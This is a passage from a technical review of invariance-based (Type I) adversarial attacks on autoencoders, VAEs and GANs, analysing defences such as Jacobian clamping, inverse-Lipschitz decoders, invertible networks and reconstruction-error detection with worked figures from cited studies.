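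Type I attacks rely on directions that the model ignores. Let n be a unit vector in such a direction, so that Jn = 0. This direction adds nothing to the penalty if the target is fixed, but adds 4(n·r)² if the target is differentiated, where n·r is the component of the reconstruction error along n. Differentiating the target therefore penalises the model for ignoring a direction, but only if its reconstructions of training images have errors in that direction. The penalty would cover a faint stroke that the model tends to drop, but not the black corners of MNIST digits, which the model reproduces correctly without encoding them.

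The bottleneck limits both versions of the penalty. For the best linear autoencoder with a 20-number code, the fixed-target penalty is zero and the other is four times the reconstruction loss. This autoencoder remains the best under either version of the training loss, so it still ignores at least 764 directions. A nonlinear model has more freedom, but both penalties act only at the training images, and the static in Sun and colleagues' attack is far from all of them.

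It is unclear which version the paper used. Read literally, the formula differentiates both occurrences of x, as common deep-learning software would unless the programmer prevented it. However, the paper's explanation is that a good autoencoder should have a small dx′/dx, where x′ is the reconstruction, and this fits a fixed target better. A small dx′/dx is also an odd aim for an autoencoder. If the output moved by only 0.051 per unit of input everywhere between two digits, their reconstructions would be at most 5.1% as far apart as the digits themselves, so the model could not reconstruct both well. The reported figures are therefore more likely to be gradients of the loss, as in the formula, and they do not provide an upper or a lower Lipschitz bound. Training a VAE in each way and attacking both with static would settle which reading matters, but nobody appears to have done so.

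### Smoother encoders and decoders

Other defences for VAEs restrict the encoder or the code. Cemgil and others trained "smooth encoders", which give similar images similar codes. Barrett and others developed VAEs with certificates, which guarantee that any input change below a certain size keeps the output close to the original output. Ramanaik, Roy and colleagues (2025) write in *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* that such guarantees depend on the Lipschitz properties of both the encoder and the decoder. These properties only set upper bounds on how much codes and outputs can change, so they do not prevent different images from having similar codes or outputs.

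In a VAE, a smoother encoder can make near-collisions more common because the code is partly random. Suppose an encoder moves the mean code by at most Lₑ per unit of input. The mean codes of two images a distance D apart then differ by at most Lₑ·D. If this bound equals the random spread σ, an ideal observer who knows both images and sees one sampled code can identify its source at most 69% of the time. The decoder has no more information than this observer, so it often produces similar outputs for the two images. Training can avoid the problem by reducing σ along with Lₑ, but that also removes some of the protection the randomness provides.

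Another approach penalises total correlation, a measure of how strongly the numbers in the code depend on one another. Lu and Chen cite work by Willetts and others in which a stronger penalty made VAEs more resistant to small changes in the image. In their own experiments on MNIST, Lu and Chen found the opposite for small changes in the code. When they raised the weight of the penalty from 1 to 50, resistance fell by 14% on one measure of image quality and by 12% on another. It did not fall steadily on two further measures.

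A defence can help against small changes at one end of an autoencoder and hurt at the other. Its effect on large changes is untested. Lu and Chen note that stronger penalties of this kind also make reconstructions less accurate. If the code then holds less information about the image, an attacker can alter the image in more ways without changing the code, though this is an inference.

Lu and Chen also tried latent adversarial training. For each batch of images, this method first trains the VAE as usual. It then searches near each image's code for an altered code that damages the output, and trains only the decoder to produce the original image from that altered code.

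Lu and Chen searched for attacks within a distance of 0.05 during training, then tested the decoder on changes of up to 1. The trained decoder did better throughout by one measure of image quality, but by the other it did better against small changes and worse against large ones. They conclude that the method protects against attacks of about the strength used in training but is "powerless" against much stronger ones.

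This training goal is the opposite of what a defence against Type I attacks on the code needs. The decoder learns to give the same output for different codes, which is the output condition of the attack on StyleGAN. Because the codes used in training are only a small distance apart, the training does not create a successful Type I attack by itself, but it makes the decoder respond less to changes in the code and could make a longer move easier. Lu and Chen remark that autoencoders with robust latent spaces tend to generate more homogeneous samples. They suggest a possible trade-off between robustness and diversity, which they leave to future research. If the trade-off exists, a defender would see different codes produce increasingly similar pictures.

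### Correcting the code at inference

Some defences correct the code of each incoming image without changing the trained model. Kuzina and others developed one that uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling procedure that moves the code step by step towards regions of high likelihood before the decoder uses it. A small malicious change often puts the code in an unlikely region, and the correction moves it back towards a likely one.

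Ramanaik and colleagues tested this defence with a new attack called GRILL. They argue that earlier attacks made autoencoders look more robust than they are. Some layers almost completely suppress certain directions, so the gradient that should guide the attacker nearly vanishes on its way back through the network. GRILL keeps the search going by maximising

δ*·(δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ₋₁),

where δ* is the change in the final output and δₖ is the change after layer k of an n-layer network. When the gradient of δ* vanishes, the gradients of the earlier layers can still guide the search, and δ* sets how much weight they get. Leaving δ* out of the formula made the attack weaker.

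Ramanaik and colleagues compared GRILL with the strongest earlier attack on each model, with the correction switched on and both attacks adapted to it. Each attack had to find one small pattern that damaged the reconstructions of many images at once. GRILL caused up to 101.99% more distortion than the earlier attack on NVAE (a large VAE with several layers of codes), 77.59% more on β-VAE, 34.96% more on TC-VAE (which uses the total-correlation penalty), and 15.30% more on DiffAE (which has a diffusion model as its decoder). It brought no gain on a masked autoencoder. They report that distortion was still lower overall with the correction than without it, but earlier tests had overstated how much protection the correction gives.

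Type I attacks exploit the suppressed directions, so the property that makes an autoencoder vulnerable to them can also make it look robust in tests of small changes. Vanishing gradients hinder a Type I search less than a search for small changes, because the term that pushes the input away from the original does not pass through the network. The search still needs a gradient to bring the output back when it drifts. An attacker without one could try to match the original's values at an earlier layer, because inputs that agree there also agree in every later layer of a deterministic network.

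The correction's effect on static depends on the likelihood it uses. If the likelihood measures only how typical the code is, the code of a successful Type I input may already be typical, and the correction would leave it unchanged. If it also measures how well the decoded picture matches the incoming image, it would penalise a clean "1" for looking nothing like static and move the code elsewhere, breaking the match with the original output. However, the VAE may have no code that produces static, so the output could still be a plausible digit, and an adaptive attacker could include the correction in the search. No published test covers either case.

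### Retraining classifiers on both kinds of example

Tang and colleagues most directly tested whether a defence against one type of attack helps against the other. They used classifiers, whose adversarial examples have correct labels that a network can learn.

Their first test retrained LeNet with adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to an original and its adversarial version. The retrained network classified 98.5% of Type II examples correctly, but only 14.2% of Type I examples. The low figure would make sense if the training pairs came from Type I examples, which their description leaves unclear. The method would then train the network to give similar scores to a "4" and to the "5" an attacker made from it, which is the mistake the defence should remove.

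In their second test, they retrained FaceNet three times. They trained one version on Type I examples, in which the face had changed from male to female or the reverse but FaceNet still classified it as the same person. They trained the other two on Type II examples, one set made with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient, and the other with projected gradient descent, which takes many. They used logit pairing for the Type II versions and ordinary adversarial training for the Type I version. The figures are the share of examples each network classified correctly, and the second column covers ordinary photographs.

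| Retrained on | Ordinary faces | Type I | Type II, single step | Type II, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I | 0.990 | 0.554 | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| Type II, single step | 0.995 | 0.110 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Type II, many steps | 0.997 | 0.140 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

Retraining on Type II examples gave almost complete protection against both Type II attacks, but the network still got 86% to 89% of Type I examples wrong. Retraining on Type I examples reduced this to 45%. These results support the claim that defences against small changes do not protect against large ones.

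Tang and colleagues also conclude that neither kind of retraining protects against the other attack. Their table does not support this for retraining on Type I examples, because the network retrained that way did almost as well on Type II examples as the networks retrained for that purpose. Type I examples may have forced it to use features it had missed, which made small disturbances less effective. However, all the test examples came from attacks on the original network. A small change that exploits the exact weights of one network may stop working after any retraining, even on ordinary photographs, and the experiment did not include a network retrained on ordinary photographs for comparison.

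The tests on Type I examples also lacked an adaptive attack. An attacker who reran the search on the retrained network would probably find new examples, so 0.554 is best read as an upper estimate of the protection.

### The missing training target

A classifier can learn from a Type I example because a person can supply the correct label. It is much less clear what an autoencoder should output when given static, so an engineer retraining the VAE of Sun and colleagues would have several possible targets.

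- **The static itself.** This follows the usual rule that the output should equal the input, but a short code cannot hold so much random detail. For static with pixel values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the best linear autoencoder with 20 numbers has an average RMSD of about 0.285. Returning plain mid-grey every time gives 0.289.
- **A clean digit.** This is what a denoising autoencoder learns for mildly noisy inputs. For static, it would reward the very behaviour that the attack exploits.
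- **A fixed warning picture, such as a blank square.** The model could learn this easily. All the static it recognised would then give the same output, so the collisions would remain, but none of them would look like a legitimate "1".
- **Anything unlike the original's output.** This removes the match without saying what should replace it, and the model might produce a different clean digit that is just as misleading.

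The first option may be better than it looks, because viewers could see that something was wrong. A model that learned to minimise its error on static would return something close to grey, since it could do no better, although different pieces of static would still share an output. It is an open question whether a VAE could learn this while still reconstructing digits well. Training on random static would also not be enough, because the attacker searches for static that works, and this static may have a faint structure that the encoder maps to a "1". The engineer would have to run the attack against the current model throughout training, as adversarial training does for small changes.

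Any of these targets also needs a boundary between mild noise, which the model should still remove, and static. A person would have to set that boundary, and mistakes could do as much harm as the unreliable labels did in the retraining by Rauter and colleagues.

The attack through the latent code is easier to train against. Its inputs are pictures from the VAE's own decoder, so they are usually fairly clean, and the target is the picture itself. Training the VAE to return d(z) when given d(z) would remove the inconsistency this attack relies on. StyleGAN presents a different difficulty because two distant codes produce the same face, and the training data doesn't determine which code should produce a different face or what that face should look like.

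### Purification and constrained outputs

Purification tries to repair a suspicious input before the main model receives it. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes this approach, which still aims to give a correct answer, from defences that reject the input. A purifier often uses a generative model of clean data. Defense-GAN, a well-known example for classifiers, searches for the latent code that generates the image closest to the input, then gives the classifier that image instead.

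Replacing an input with the closest picture a purifier can generate makes sense when a small disturbance covers a legitimate image. Static contains no legitimate image to recover, but the purifier still returns a picture. If that picture is a clean "1", the autoencoder reconstructs it accurately, and the large gap between its input and output, which would have been the best sign of trouble, disappears. An operator could still find the gap by comparing the original input with the purified one, so a system with a purifier should keep both.

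Purification cannot remove the purifier's own collisions. If P is the purifier and P(x′) = P(x), then G(P(x′)) = G(P(x)) for every autoencoder G. Purification may still disrupt an attack by someone who does not know about the purifier. For example, static that the autoencoder alone turns into a "1" might be closer to a generated "8" than to any generated "1", in which case the final output would be an "8". An adaptive attacker would search through both models together or attack the purifier directly.

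*A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes a defence that trains many autoencoders and picks one for each input, so that an attacker who cannot predict the choice has to deceive all of them. An attacker restricted to small changes must do this within a tight limit, but a Type I attacker has much more room. If m encoders each turn 784 pixels into 20 numbers, at least 784 − 20m independent directions leave all their codes unchanged to first order. Ten encoders leave at least 584 such directions, and this minimum falls to zero only with 40 encoders. These counts apply only to small steps, and a near match might be possible even with more than 40.

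Constraints on the output raise a similar problem. RoCGAN, a GAN that turns one image into another, shares its decoder with an autoencoder for the desired outputs. This is meant to keep the outputs close to realistic images even when the input is very noisy, which is useful for repairing damaged photographs. In a Type I attack, however, the failure is a realistic output from a meaningless input, so a better constraint would make the false picture more convincing. Such a design could resist the attack only if different inputs also led to different realistic outputs, which the constraint does not require.

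## Training that makes different inputs give different outputs

A training defence against Type I attacks has to raise α, the lower Lipschitz bound, so that a large change in the input forces a visible change in the output. Several methods encourage this, but engineers developed nearly all of them to make GANs produce more varied pictures or train more reliably, or to make VAEs use their codes. The GAN methods date from 2018 and 2019, before Sun and colleagues published their attack. Any claim about a method's effect on that attack is therefore an inference from its formula and from results on related problems.

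### Jacobian clamping

In *Is Generator Conditioning Causally Related to GAN Performance?* (2018), Odena, Buckman and colleagues studied how evenly a generator responds to changes in its code. At a given code, the singular values of the generator's Jacobian measure how fast the picture changes as the code moves in different directions. The researchers summarised these values by the condition number, the square of the largest divided by the square of the smallest. In a GAN trained on MNIST, the logarithm of this number rose to between 12 and 20. If these are natural logarithms, the picture changed about 400 to 22,000 times faster in the most sensitive direction than in the least sensitive one. A Type I attacker would move the code along the insensitive directions.

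Odena and colleagues then trained ten GANs that differed only in their random starting weights. The condition number stayed high or kept growing in about half of them, and these generators often left out some digits entirely. The researchers drew 360 pictures from each generator and counted how many showed the rarest digit. The correlation between that count and the average logarithm of the condition number was −0.86.

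Their remedy, Jacobian clamping, adds a penalty during training. For each code z, the program takes a random step δ of length 1 and computes

Q = ‖G(z + δ) − G(z)‖ / ‖δ‖.

It then adds

max(Q − 20, 0)² + max(1 − Q, 0)²

to the generator's loss. The penalty is zero while Q stays between 1 and 20, and grows when the picture changes too much or too little. The lower limit resembles a demand that α be at least 1, and the upper limit keeps the generator from becoming too sensitive to small changes.

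With clamping, all the MNIST runs scored about as well as the best runs without it. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, nine of ten runs avoided the badly conditioned group. In the tenth, the penalty failed to hold Q within its limits. Clamping improved the average result but not the best one, and it doubles the number of codes the generator must process in each training step.

The penalty can fail as a defence because it tests random directions, which can miss a single direction in which the output doesn't change. For example, a linear generator with a 100-number code might change the picture at rate 2 in 99 directions and not at all in the last. A random step has only about 1% of its squared length in that last direction. Q falls below 1 only if that share exceeds 75%, which is so improbable that it would never happen in training. The penalty would stay at zero, while an attacker could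 move the code along the last direction as far as the model accepts.

### Collisions between distant codes

Clamping also compares only codes that lie close together. With a 64-number code, two random draws are typically about 11 apart, while the step δ has length 1. A generator that winds a line round a circle, here of radius 5, passes such a test despite its collisions:

G(t) = (5 cos 2t, 5 sin 2t).

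At any t, a step of length 1 in either direction moves the output by 10 sin 1 ≈ 8.4. This is between 1 and 20, so the clamping penalty is zero everywhere. But t = −π/2 and t = π/2 (about −1.57 and 1.57) give the same point, and both are ordinary draws from a standard normal distribution.

Odena and colleagues deliberately built a generator with a similar fault. They trained it, without a discriminator, to memorise 10,000 pairs of codes and pictures. Half the pictures were random digits, and the other half were copies of a single "4". The generator learned to produce the same "4" for 5,000 different codes, and it often produced something close to that "4" for new random codes. Yet its condition number was better than the well-behaved GANs'.

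This doesn't prove that the generator would have met clamping's limits, and Odena and colleagues did not apply clamping to it. The condition number is a ratio, so a generator that responds very weakly in every direction can still have an excellent one, whereas clamping also sets an absolute minimum for Q. The experiment does show that a generator can respond evenly around each code and still produce the same picture from thousands of codes.

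### Losses that compare random pairs

Two methods from 2019 compare codes that may be far apart. Both address conditional GANs, which receive a second input besides the random code, such as a sketch to turn into a photograph. These generators often rely on the second input and ignore the code. Mao, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Mode Seeking Generative Adversarial Networks for Diverse Image Synthesis*, draw two random codes z₁ and z₂ for the same second input c and reward the generator for a large value of

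‖G(c, z₁) − G(c, z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖.

α is a lower bound on this quantity. Mao and colleagues tested the reward on Pix2Pix, a model that translates one kind of image into another, using it to turn building plans into pictures of façades. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures; lower is better. They measured diversity by averaging LPIPS, an estimate of how different two pictures look, over pairs of outputs.

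| Weight of the reward | FID (lower is better) | LPIPS (higher is more diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 134.95 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 126.31 | 0.0155 |
| 0.5 | 88.41 | 0.0929 |
| 1 | 92.45 | 0.1888 |
| 3 | 338.45 | 0.1393 |

Without the reward, the generator practically ignored its code, so an attacker could have replaced any code with any other and kept the picture. The reward removed this failure and added almost no computing time. Weights up to 1 also improved quality, but at a weight of 3, training became unstable and quality and diversity fell.

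Yang, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-Sensitive Conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, use almost the same reward and state the goal more directly: they want a one-to-one mapping from codes to outputs. Their version has a cap τ, so the generator maximises the average of

min(‖G(c, z₁) − G(c, z₂)‖ / ‖z₁ − z₂‖, τ).

On a similar façade task, a weight of 8 lowered the FID from 85.07 to 57.20 and raised LPIPS from 0.01 to 0.18. With a weight of 20, LPIPS rose only to 0.20, but the FID rose to 191.

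Yang and colleagues introduced the cap for numerical stability, and they omit it when the generator's outputs are bounded, as pixel values usually are. The cap matters more for a defence than for their purpose, because without it large ratios for some pairs of codes can offset collisions in others. Suppose four pairs have ratios of 1, 1, 1 and 1 in one generator and 2, 2, 0 and 0 in another. The plain average is 1 for both, although the second generator has two collisions. With τ = 1, the averages are 1 and 0.5, so the capped reward is higher for the generator without collisions.

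Even with a cap, the reward is based on an average, while an attacker looks for the worst pair. Yang and colleagues show that one training step can pull the outputs of many neighbouring codes towards the same picture, and that how far this effect reaches depends on the smallest ratio between the code and any other. Their loss raises the average ratio, which can grow while the smallest one stays at zero. A version made for defence could search for a distant code with nearly the same picture, as Sun and colleagues' program does, and apply the reward to that pair. Neither method does this. Both hold the second input fixed, so they don't defend against an attacker who changes only the sketch.

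Raising the ratio can also make the picture change more when the code changes slightly. Yang and colleagues prove that the average ratio can never exceed the generator's average steepness along the lines between the codes, so a larger reward may require a steeper generator. Jacobian clamping limits this effect through its upper bound on Q, but the plain mode-seeking reward has no such limit.

An engineer could apply the same reward to an autoencoder, using pairs of images instead of pairs of codes. For two real images, a good reconstruction already gives a ratio near 1, so the reward would add little. For two pieces of random static, a linear autoencoder with a 20-number code can preserve at most about √(20/784), or 16%, of the distance between them on average. Even then, pairs that differ only in directions the autoencoder ignores have a ratio of exactly zero.

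### Path length regularisation in StyleGAN2

Sun and colleagues attacked the first StyleGAN. Its successor, StyleGAN2, uses a penalty that bears directly on the attack. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) describes the aim as a generator in which a step of fixed size in the intermediate code w produces a change of fixed, non-zero size in the picture. The penalty, called path length regularisation, is the average of

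(‖Jᵀy‖ − a)²

over random codes w and random noise images y. J is the Jacobian of the synthesis network at w, and a is a running average of ‖Jᵀy‖. In high dimensions, the penalty is smallest when J stretches every direction of w by the same factor at every code.

The paper's hypothesis about why this helps also suggests why GANs are open to Type I attacks. The hypothesis is that the discriminator penalises broken pictures during training, and the quickest way for the generator to improve is to stretch the region of codes that gives good ones. Broken pictures then occupy small regions where the output changes rapidly. If this is right, an attacker can move a code a long way within the stretched regions with little effect on the picture, and path length regularisation counteracts the stretching.

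The penalty's effect on image quality depended on the data. Adding it to an otherwise identical model barely changed the FID on photographs of faces, from 4.38 to 4.34, but worsened it on photographs of cars, from 2.83 to 3.43. The finished StyleGAN2 reached 2.32 on cars, better than the first StyleGAN's 3.27, but only with further changes to the architecture and larger networks.

The penalty barely changes when a single direction in the code stops affecting the output, which is a weakness for a defender. Suppose that J stretches all directions of a 512-number code equally, and then one direction collapses to zero while the others grow slightly to keep the total the same. Under the standard approximation for the spread of ‖Jᵀy‖, the penalty rises by only about 0.2%. If half of the directions collapsed, the penalty would double, but the typical deviation of ‖Jᵀy‖ from a would rise only from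 about 3% of a to about 4%.

In practice, larger deviations probably outweigh such differences. *Prior Image-Constrained Reconstruction using Style-Based Generative Models* (2021) measured the overall size of J, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, in one trained StyleGAN2. The average was about 80.1, and the spread between codes was about 16.7, or 21% of the average. The overall rate at which the pictures change is therefore only roughly the same at different codes. This measurement doesn't give the smallest singular value, which sets the local limit on an attack.

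Given a picture from StyleGAN2, a search program can find a code that reproduces it almost perfectly, whereas with the first StyleGAN it often found only a rough match. This isn't evidence of resistance, because the test measures how close the reproduced picture is to the given one, not how close the recovered code is to the original. A search that ended at a distant code with the same picture would count as a success in this test, and it would also be a successful Type I attack. A smoother generator could even help the attacker, since the attack relies on the same kind of search. Researchers could look for collisions with little compute by running the search from many starting points and comparing the recovered codes.

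*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* also points out that choosing a separate w for each layer lets a program match a picture more closely, and even reproduce arbitrary images that should have no code. With 18 layers, an attacker can then vary 9,216 numbers instead of 512. A GAN service that accepts only z, or only a single w for all layers, leaves much less room for collisions.

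### Decoders with a guaranteed lower bound

A penalty encourages a lower bound without guaranteeing one. *Controlling Posterior Collapse by an Inverse Lipschitz Constraint on the Decoder Network* (Kinoshita, Oono and colleagues, 2023) builds the bound into a VAE's decoder to prevent posterior collapse, in which the encoder gives every image the same distribution of codes. The decoder then receives no information about the image, so every input leads to the same range of outputs, which is the most extreme form of the failure that a Type I attack exploits.

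Their decoder contains a network f that satisfies

‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ ≥ β‖z − z′‖

for every pair of codes, where β is a number the engineer chooses. They obtain it from a convex function, one whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. Let g be the gradient of such a function and set f(z) = βz + g(z). The guarantee follows in three steps.

1. Because the function is convex, its gradient never points backwards: (g(z) − g(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ 0.
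2. Adding the term βz gives (f(z) − f(z′))·(z − z′) ≥ β‖z − z′‖².
3. The left side cannot exceed ‖f(z) − f(z′)‖ · ‖z − z′‖. Dividing by ‖z − z′‖ gives the bound.

The argument holds even when z and z′ are far apart, so it rules out the distant collisions that local penalties miss. A gradient has as many outputs as inputs, but a decoder needs more outputs than inputs. Kinoshita and colleagues therefore apply one gradient network to the code, pad the result with zeros to the required length, and apply a second gradient network. The bound for the whole decoder is the product of the two networks' bounds.

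They prove that, for each image x in the data,

F ≥ β² × (average of ‖T(x) − E[T | z]‖² over random codes z).

T(x) is a summary of the image x, in simple cases the pixels themselves, and E[T | z] is its expected value in images decoded from the code z. F measures how much the distribution of codes that could have produced x differs from the distribution of all codes, and it is zero if x reveals nothing about its code. Increasing β therefore forces the image to carry more information about the code. Kinoshita and colleagues contrast this with an earlier decoder by Wang and others that is only one-to-one, which prevents exact collapse but not near collapse. The proof assumes that the encoder computes the distribution of codes for each image exactly.

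With such a decoder, a Type I attack could succeed only through the encoder. If two decoded outputs differ by at most ξ, their codes can differ by at most ξ/β, so an attacker could no longer get similar pictures from clearly different codes. But if the encoder gives a "1" and a piece of static the same code, the decoder must return the same output for both. Every compressing encoder gives some different inputs the same code, and no property of the decoder can prevent that.

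The attack through the latent code would also depend only on the encoder, because the attacker's picture d(z) would now differ clearly from the original's reconstruction. If the decoder has no collisions, the encoder can be trained to recover the code of every decoded picture, which would block that attack.

The guarantee also may not cover the final picture, because the network f outputs the parameters of a probability distribution, which are not necessarily the pixel values. For black-and-white digits, a common choice is one parameter per pixel, which a sigmoid function converts into a brightness between 0 and 1. Parameters of 10 and 20 are far apart, but the resulting brightness values differ by less than 0.0001. Two distant codes can therefore produce nearly identical pictures even when β is large. Defending the picture itself would require enforcing the bound on the final pixels, and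 only over a limited region of codes, because codes can be arbitrarily far apart while the distance between pictures is limited.

### Invertible and injective networks

Another way to exclude collisions is to use only layers that can run backwards. A typical example is the affine coupling layer. It splits its input into two parts a and b, leaves a unchanged and replaces b with

b′ = b·exp(s(a)) + t(a),

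where s and t can be any networks. To undo the step, the program computes s(a) and t(a) again from the unchanged part and solves for b. A stack of such layers, with the parts mixed in between, is invertible whatever the weights.

In exact arithmetic, no two inputs can then give the same output, but on a computer they can, because of rounding. If s(a) = −20 and t(a) = 1, the layer multiplies b by about 0.000000002 and adds 1. With 32-bit numbers, b = 0.2 and b = 0.9 both give exactly 1, so running the layer backwards cannot recover b. Behrmann and others found that common invertible networks can fail in this way. They call the problem "exploding inverses" because the inverse has to magnify tiny differences enormously.

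A Type I attacker would benefit long before the arithmetic fails. At s(a) = −5, moving b by 1 changes the output by less than 0.007. Dropping the scaling factor, so that b′ = b + t(a), doesn't fix this, because if t has a slope of 100, the layer still stretches one direction by a factor of about 100 and shrinks another by the same factor. Invertibility alone therefore doesn't guarantee a useful α.

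Residual blocks offer an explicit bound. Such a block computes x + g(x), and Jacobsen and colleagues cite work by Behrmann and others showing that networks of this design are invertible under mild conditions. If g changes by at most c per unit of input, with c below 1, the triangle inequality gives

(1 − c)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖output − output′‖ ≤ (1 + c)‖x − x′‖.

A network with such limits on both sides, for all pairs of inputs, is called bi-Lipschitz. The limits get weaker with each added block. Ten blocks with c = 0.5 guarantee only that distances stay between 0.001 and 58 times their original size. With c = 0.1, the range narrows to between 0.35 and 2.6 times, but each block can change its input only slightly, so the network may need many more blocks.

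These designs suit generators better than compressing autoencoders. An injective flow extends a short code to the length of a picture, for instance by adding zeros, and passes the result through invertible layers. No two codes then give the same picture, and if the layers are bi-Lipschitz, α has a guaranteed value. The extension adds computation because every later layer must handle as many numbers as the picture contains, which is more than three million for StyleGAN's images.

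The distances between codes and between pictures limit what even an ideal generator could guarantee. Two random codes of 512 standard normal numbers are typically about 32 apart, while two pictures can differ by an RMSD of at most 1, so α can be at most about 1/32 RMSD per unit of code. At that α, an attacker who may change the picture by 0.049, the average in Sun and colleagues' StyleGAN attack, could still move the code by up to about 1.6. If random pictures differ by only 0.3, the attacker could move it by up to about 5.2. Both are small fractions of the usual distance between codes, so either limit would restrict the attacker substantially, but achieving it would require a generator that spreads its pictures almost perfectly evenly.

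Invertibility can make the attack easier against a compressing autoencoder. If the encoder keeps the first 20 outputs of an invertible network as its code, an attacker can match any original's code without a search by swapping the outputs left out of the code, as Jacobsen and colleagues did with the outputs their classifier ignored. The match is exact unless the swap pushes pixels outside the permitted range.

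### Training classifiers to use what they ignore

Jacobsen and colleagues used the same invertible classifier in a defence designed specifically against excessive invariance. The usual loss lets class information stay in the remainder, the numbers not used for classification. Their independence cross-entropy adds a second classifier, which learns to predict the label from the remainder alone. The two networks train against each other, much as in a GAN, so the main network learns to remove label information from the remainder. Because the main network is invertible, it cannot destroy this information and has to move it into the scores. A further term encourages the remainder to follow a simple, independent distribution.

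They prove that if the remainder holds no information about the label, the scores hold all the information about the label that the image contains. This remains true when an attacker alters the images, as long as the changes don't make the remainder informative about the label or create clues that work only when the scores and the remainder are combined.

On MNIST, the new loss left the main network's test error almost unchanged, at 0.38% compared with 0.39% before, but raised the second classifier's error from 0.34% to 27.70%. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that they removed most of the label information from the remainder, but the second classifier still gets about 72% of digits right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The theorem's condition is therefore not met, and the evidence for the defence comes from the experiments. With the new loss, when they kept a digit's scores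 and gradually exchanged its remaining numbers for those of another digit, the picture changed in style but still showed the same digit. With the usual loss, the same exchange turned one digit into another.

They also tried the loss on the digits in which a pixel revealed the label, and on a second version in which the background texture did. For the test, they removed the pixel or assigned the textures at random. The figures are the percentages of test images that each network misclassified.

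| Network and loss | Revealing pixel removed | Textures randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, usual loss | 73.80 | 87.83 |
| Invertible network, usual loss | 57.09 | 73.71 |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.73 | 59.99 |

Jacobsen and colleagues report an improvement of up to 38 percentage points (39 by their own figures), but this compares two different architectures. On the same invertible network, the new loss lowered the error by about 22 points for the pixel and 14 for the textures. The network trained with the new loss still misclassified more than a third of the digits in the easier case.

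An autoencoder is trained without labels, so this loss would need a substitute. An engineer could list the properties that the code must preserve, such as the identity of a face, and train a second network to predict them from the information that the encoder discards. The encoder would then have to put those properties into the code. This would reduce collisions between real images that differ in a listed property, but it would do little about static, which has no identity to preserve.

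Balanced adversarial training, which Chen and others proposed in 2022 for text classifiers, trains against both kinds of error at once. A classifier can change its answer when someone swaps a word for a synonym, or keep its answer when someone inserts an antonym that reverses the meaning. The method uses examples of both. It pulls the internal representation of a sentence towards that of its paraphrase and pushes it away from that of the sentence with the altered meaning. One common way to write such a goal is

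max(0, m + ‖e(x) − e(x⁺)‖ − ‖e(x) − e(x⁻)‖),

where x⁺ has the same meaning as x, x⁻ has a different one, and m is the margin by which the second distance should exceed the first.

This formula would transfer to an image encoder more easily than a loss based on labels. For a digit x, x⁺ could be the same digit with mild noise, and x⁻ could be static that the attack program has just matched to x. The encoder would learn to keep removing the noise while sending the static to a different code. A 20-number code has room for this because the static only has to avoid the codes of real digits, not have a unique code. But each training step separates only one pair, and the attacker can search all the other images that the encoder still places near the "1". Rauter and colleagues' combined training on MNIST recovered only part of the lost resistance to invariance-based examples, which suggests that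 progress could be slow even when people supply the correct labels.

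## Detecting manipulated inputs

The simplest test for a manipulated input compares an autoencoder's input with its output. The autoencoder reproduces an ordinary digit fairly closely, but it turns the static in Sun and colleagues' attack into a clean "1". Nobody appears to have run this test against a Type I attack, but the published distances are enough to estimate how well it would work.

### Comparing the input with the output

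Let x be the original and x′ the attacker's version. One route from x′ to x goes through the two outputs: from x′ to G(x′), then to G(x), then to x. By the triangle inequality, the direct distance cannot be longer than this detour. Rearranging gives

‖x′ − G(x′)‖ ≥ ‖x′ − x‖ − ‖x − G(x)‖ − ‖G(x) − G(x′)‖.

The reconstruction error of the attacked input is at least the distance between the two inputs, minus the original's own reconstruction error, minus the distance between the two outputs. This minimum grows as the attacker moves the input farther and matches the outputs more closely. For the attack on MNIST images, the averages that Sun and colleagues report give a minimum of 0.611 − 0.099 − 0.059 = 0.453, more than four times the model's ordinary error.

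A sender can reject every input whose error exceeds a threshold τ. Any legitimate original must pass the same check, so its error is also at most τ. If the outputs differ by at most ξ, an attacker whose input passes can have moved it by at most 2τ + ξ. An attack that moves the input by ζ is impossible if τ is below (ζ − ξ)/2, the value in the last column.

| Data | What the attacker altered | Ordinary error | Least error after the attack | Threshold below which the attack fails |
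|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Image | 0.099 | 0.453 | 0.276 |
| SVHN | Image | 0.036 | 0.213 | 0.124 |
| CelebA | Image | 0.040 | 0.239 | 0.139 |
| MNIST | Latent code | 0.099 | 0.019 | 0.059 |
| SVHN | Latent code | 0.036 | 0.169 | 0.102 |

In four of the five cases, a threshold of two and a half times the ordinary error would rule out an attack of the reported size. The exception is the latent-code attack on MNIST, where the threshold would have to be 0.059. That is well below the ordinary error, so the sender would also reject most unmanipulated digits. A looser check might still catch this attack, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

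These figures are estimates because they combine averages. The inequality holds for averages if all three distances come from the same images, but the ordinary errors and attack distances may come from different sets. An average is also a poor guide to the easiest case, which an attacker would look for. Without the spread of the ordinary errors, we can't tell how many unmanipulated images a given threshold would reject.

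The limit of 2τ + ξ holds for any search method because it follows from the triangle inequality. An attacker who knows the threshold can add a penalty for exceeding it and end up just below it, but the limit still applies. Most detectors of adversarial examples have no such guarantee.

### What can still pass

Suppose the sender of MNIST digits sets the threshold at 0.198, twice the ordinary error. With an output distance of 0.059, an attacker could in principle move the input by up to 0.455. However, the check also requires the input to resemble its own output, so static would fail if the output is a clean "1".

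An altered digit is harder to exclude. An RMSD of 0.198 allows 30 of the 784 pixels to flip between pure black and pure white. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments on classifiers, changing about 26 well-chosen pixels was often enough to turn one digit into another. The input could therefore be a "9" and the output a "4" without triggering an alarm. Lowering the threshold to the ordinary error of 0.099 would allow only seven such flips, but it would probably reject a large share of unaltered digits.

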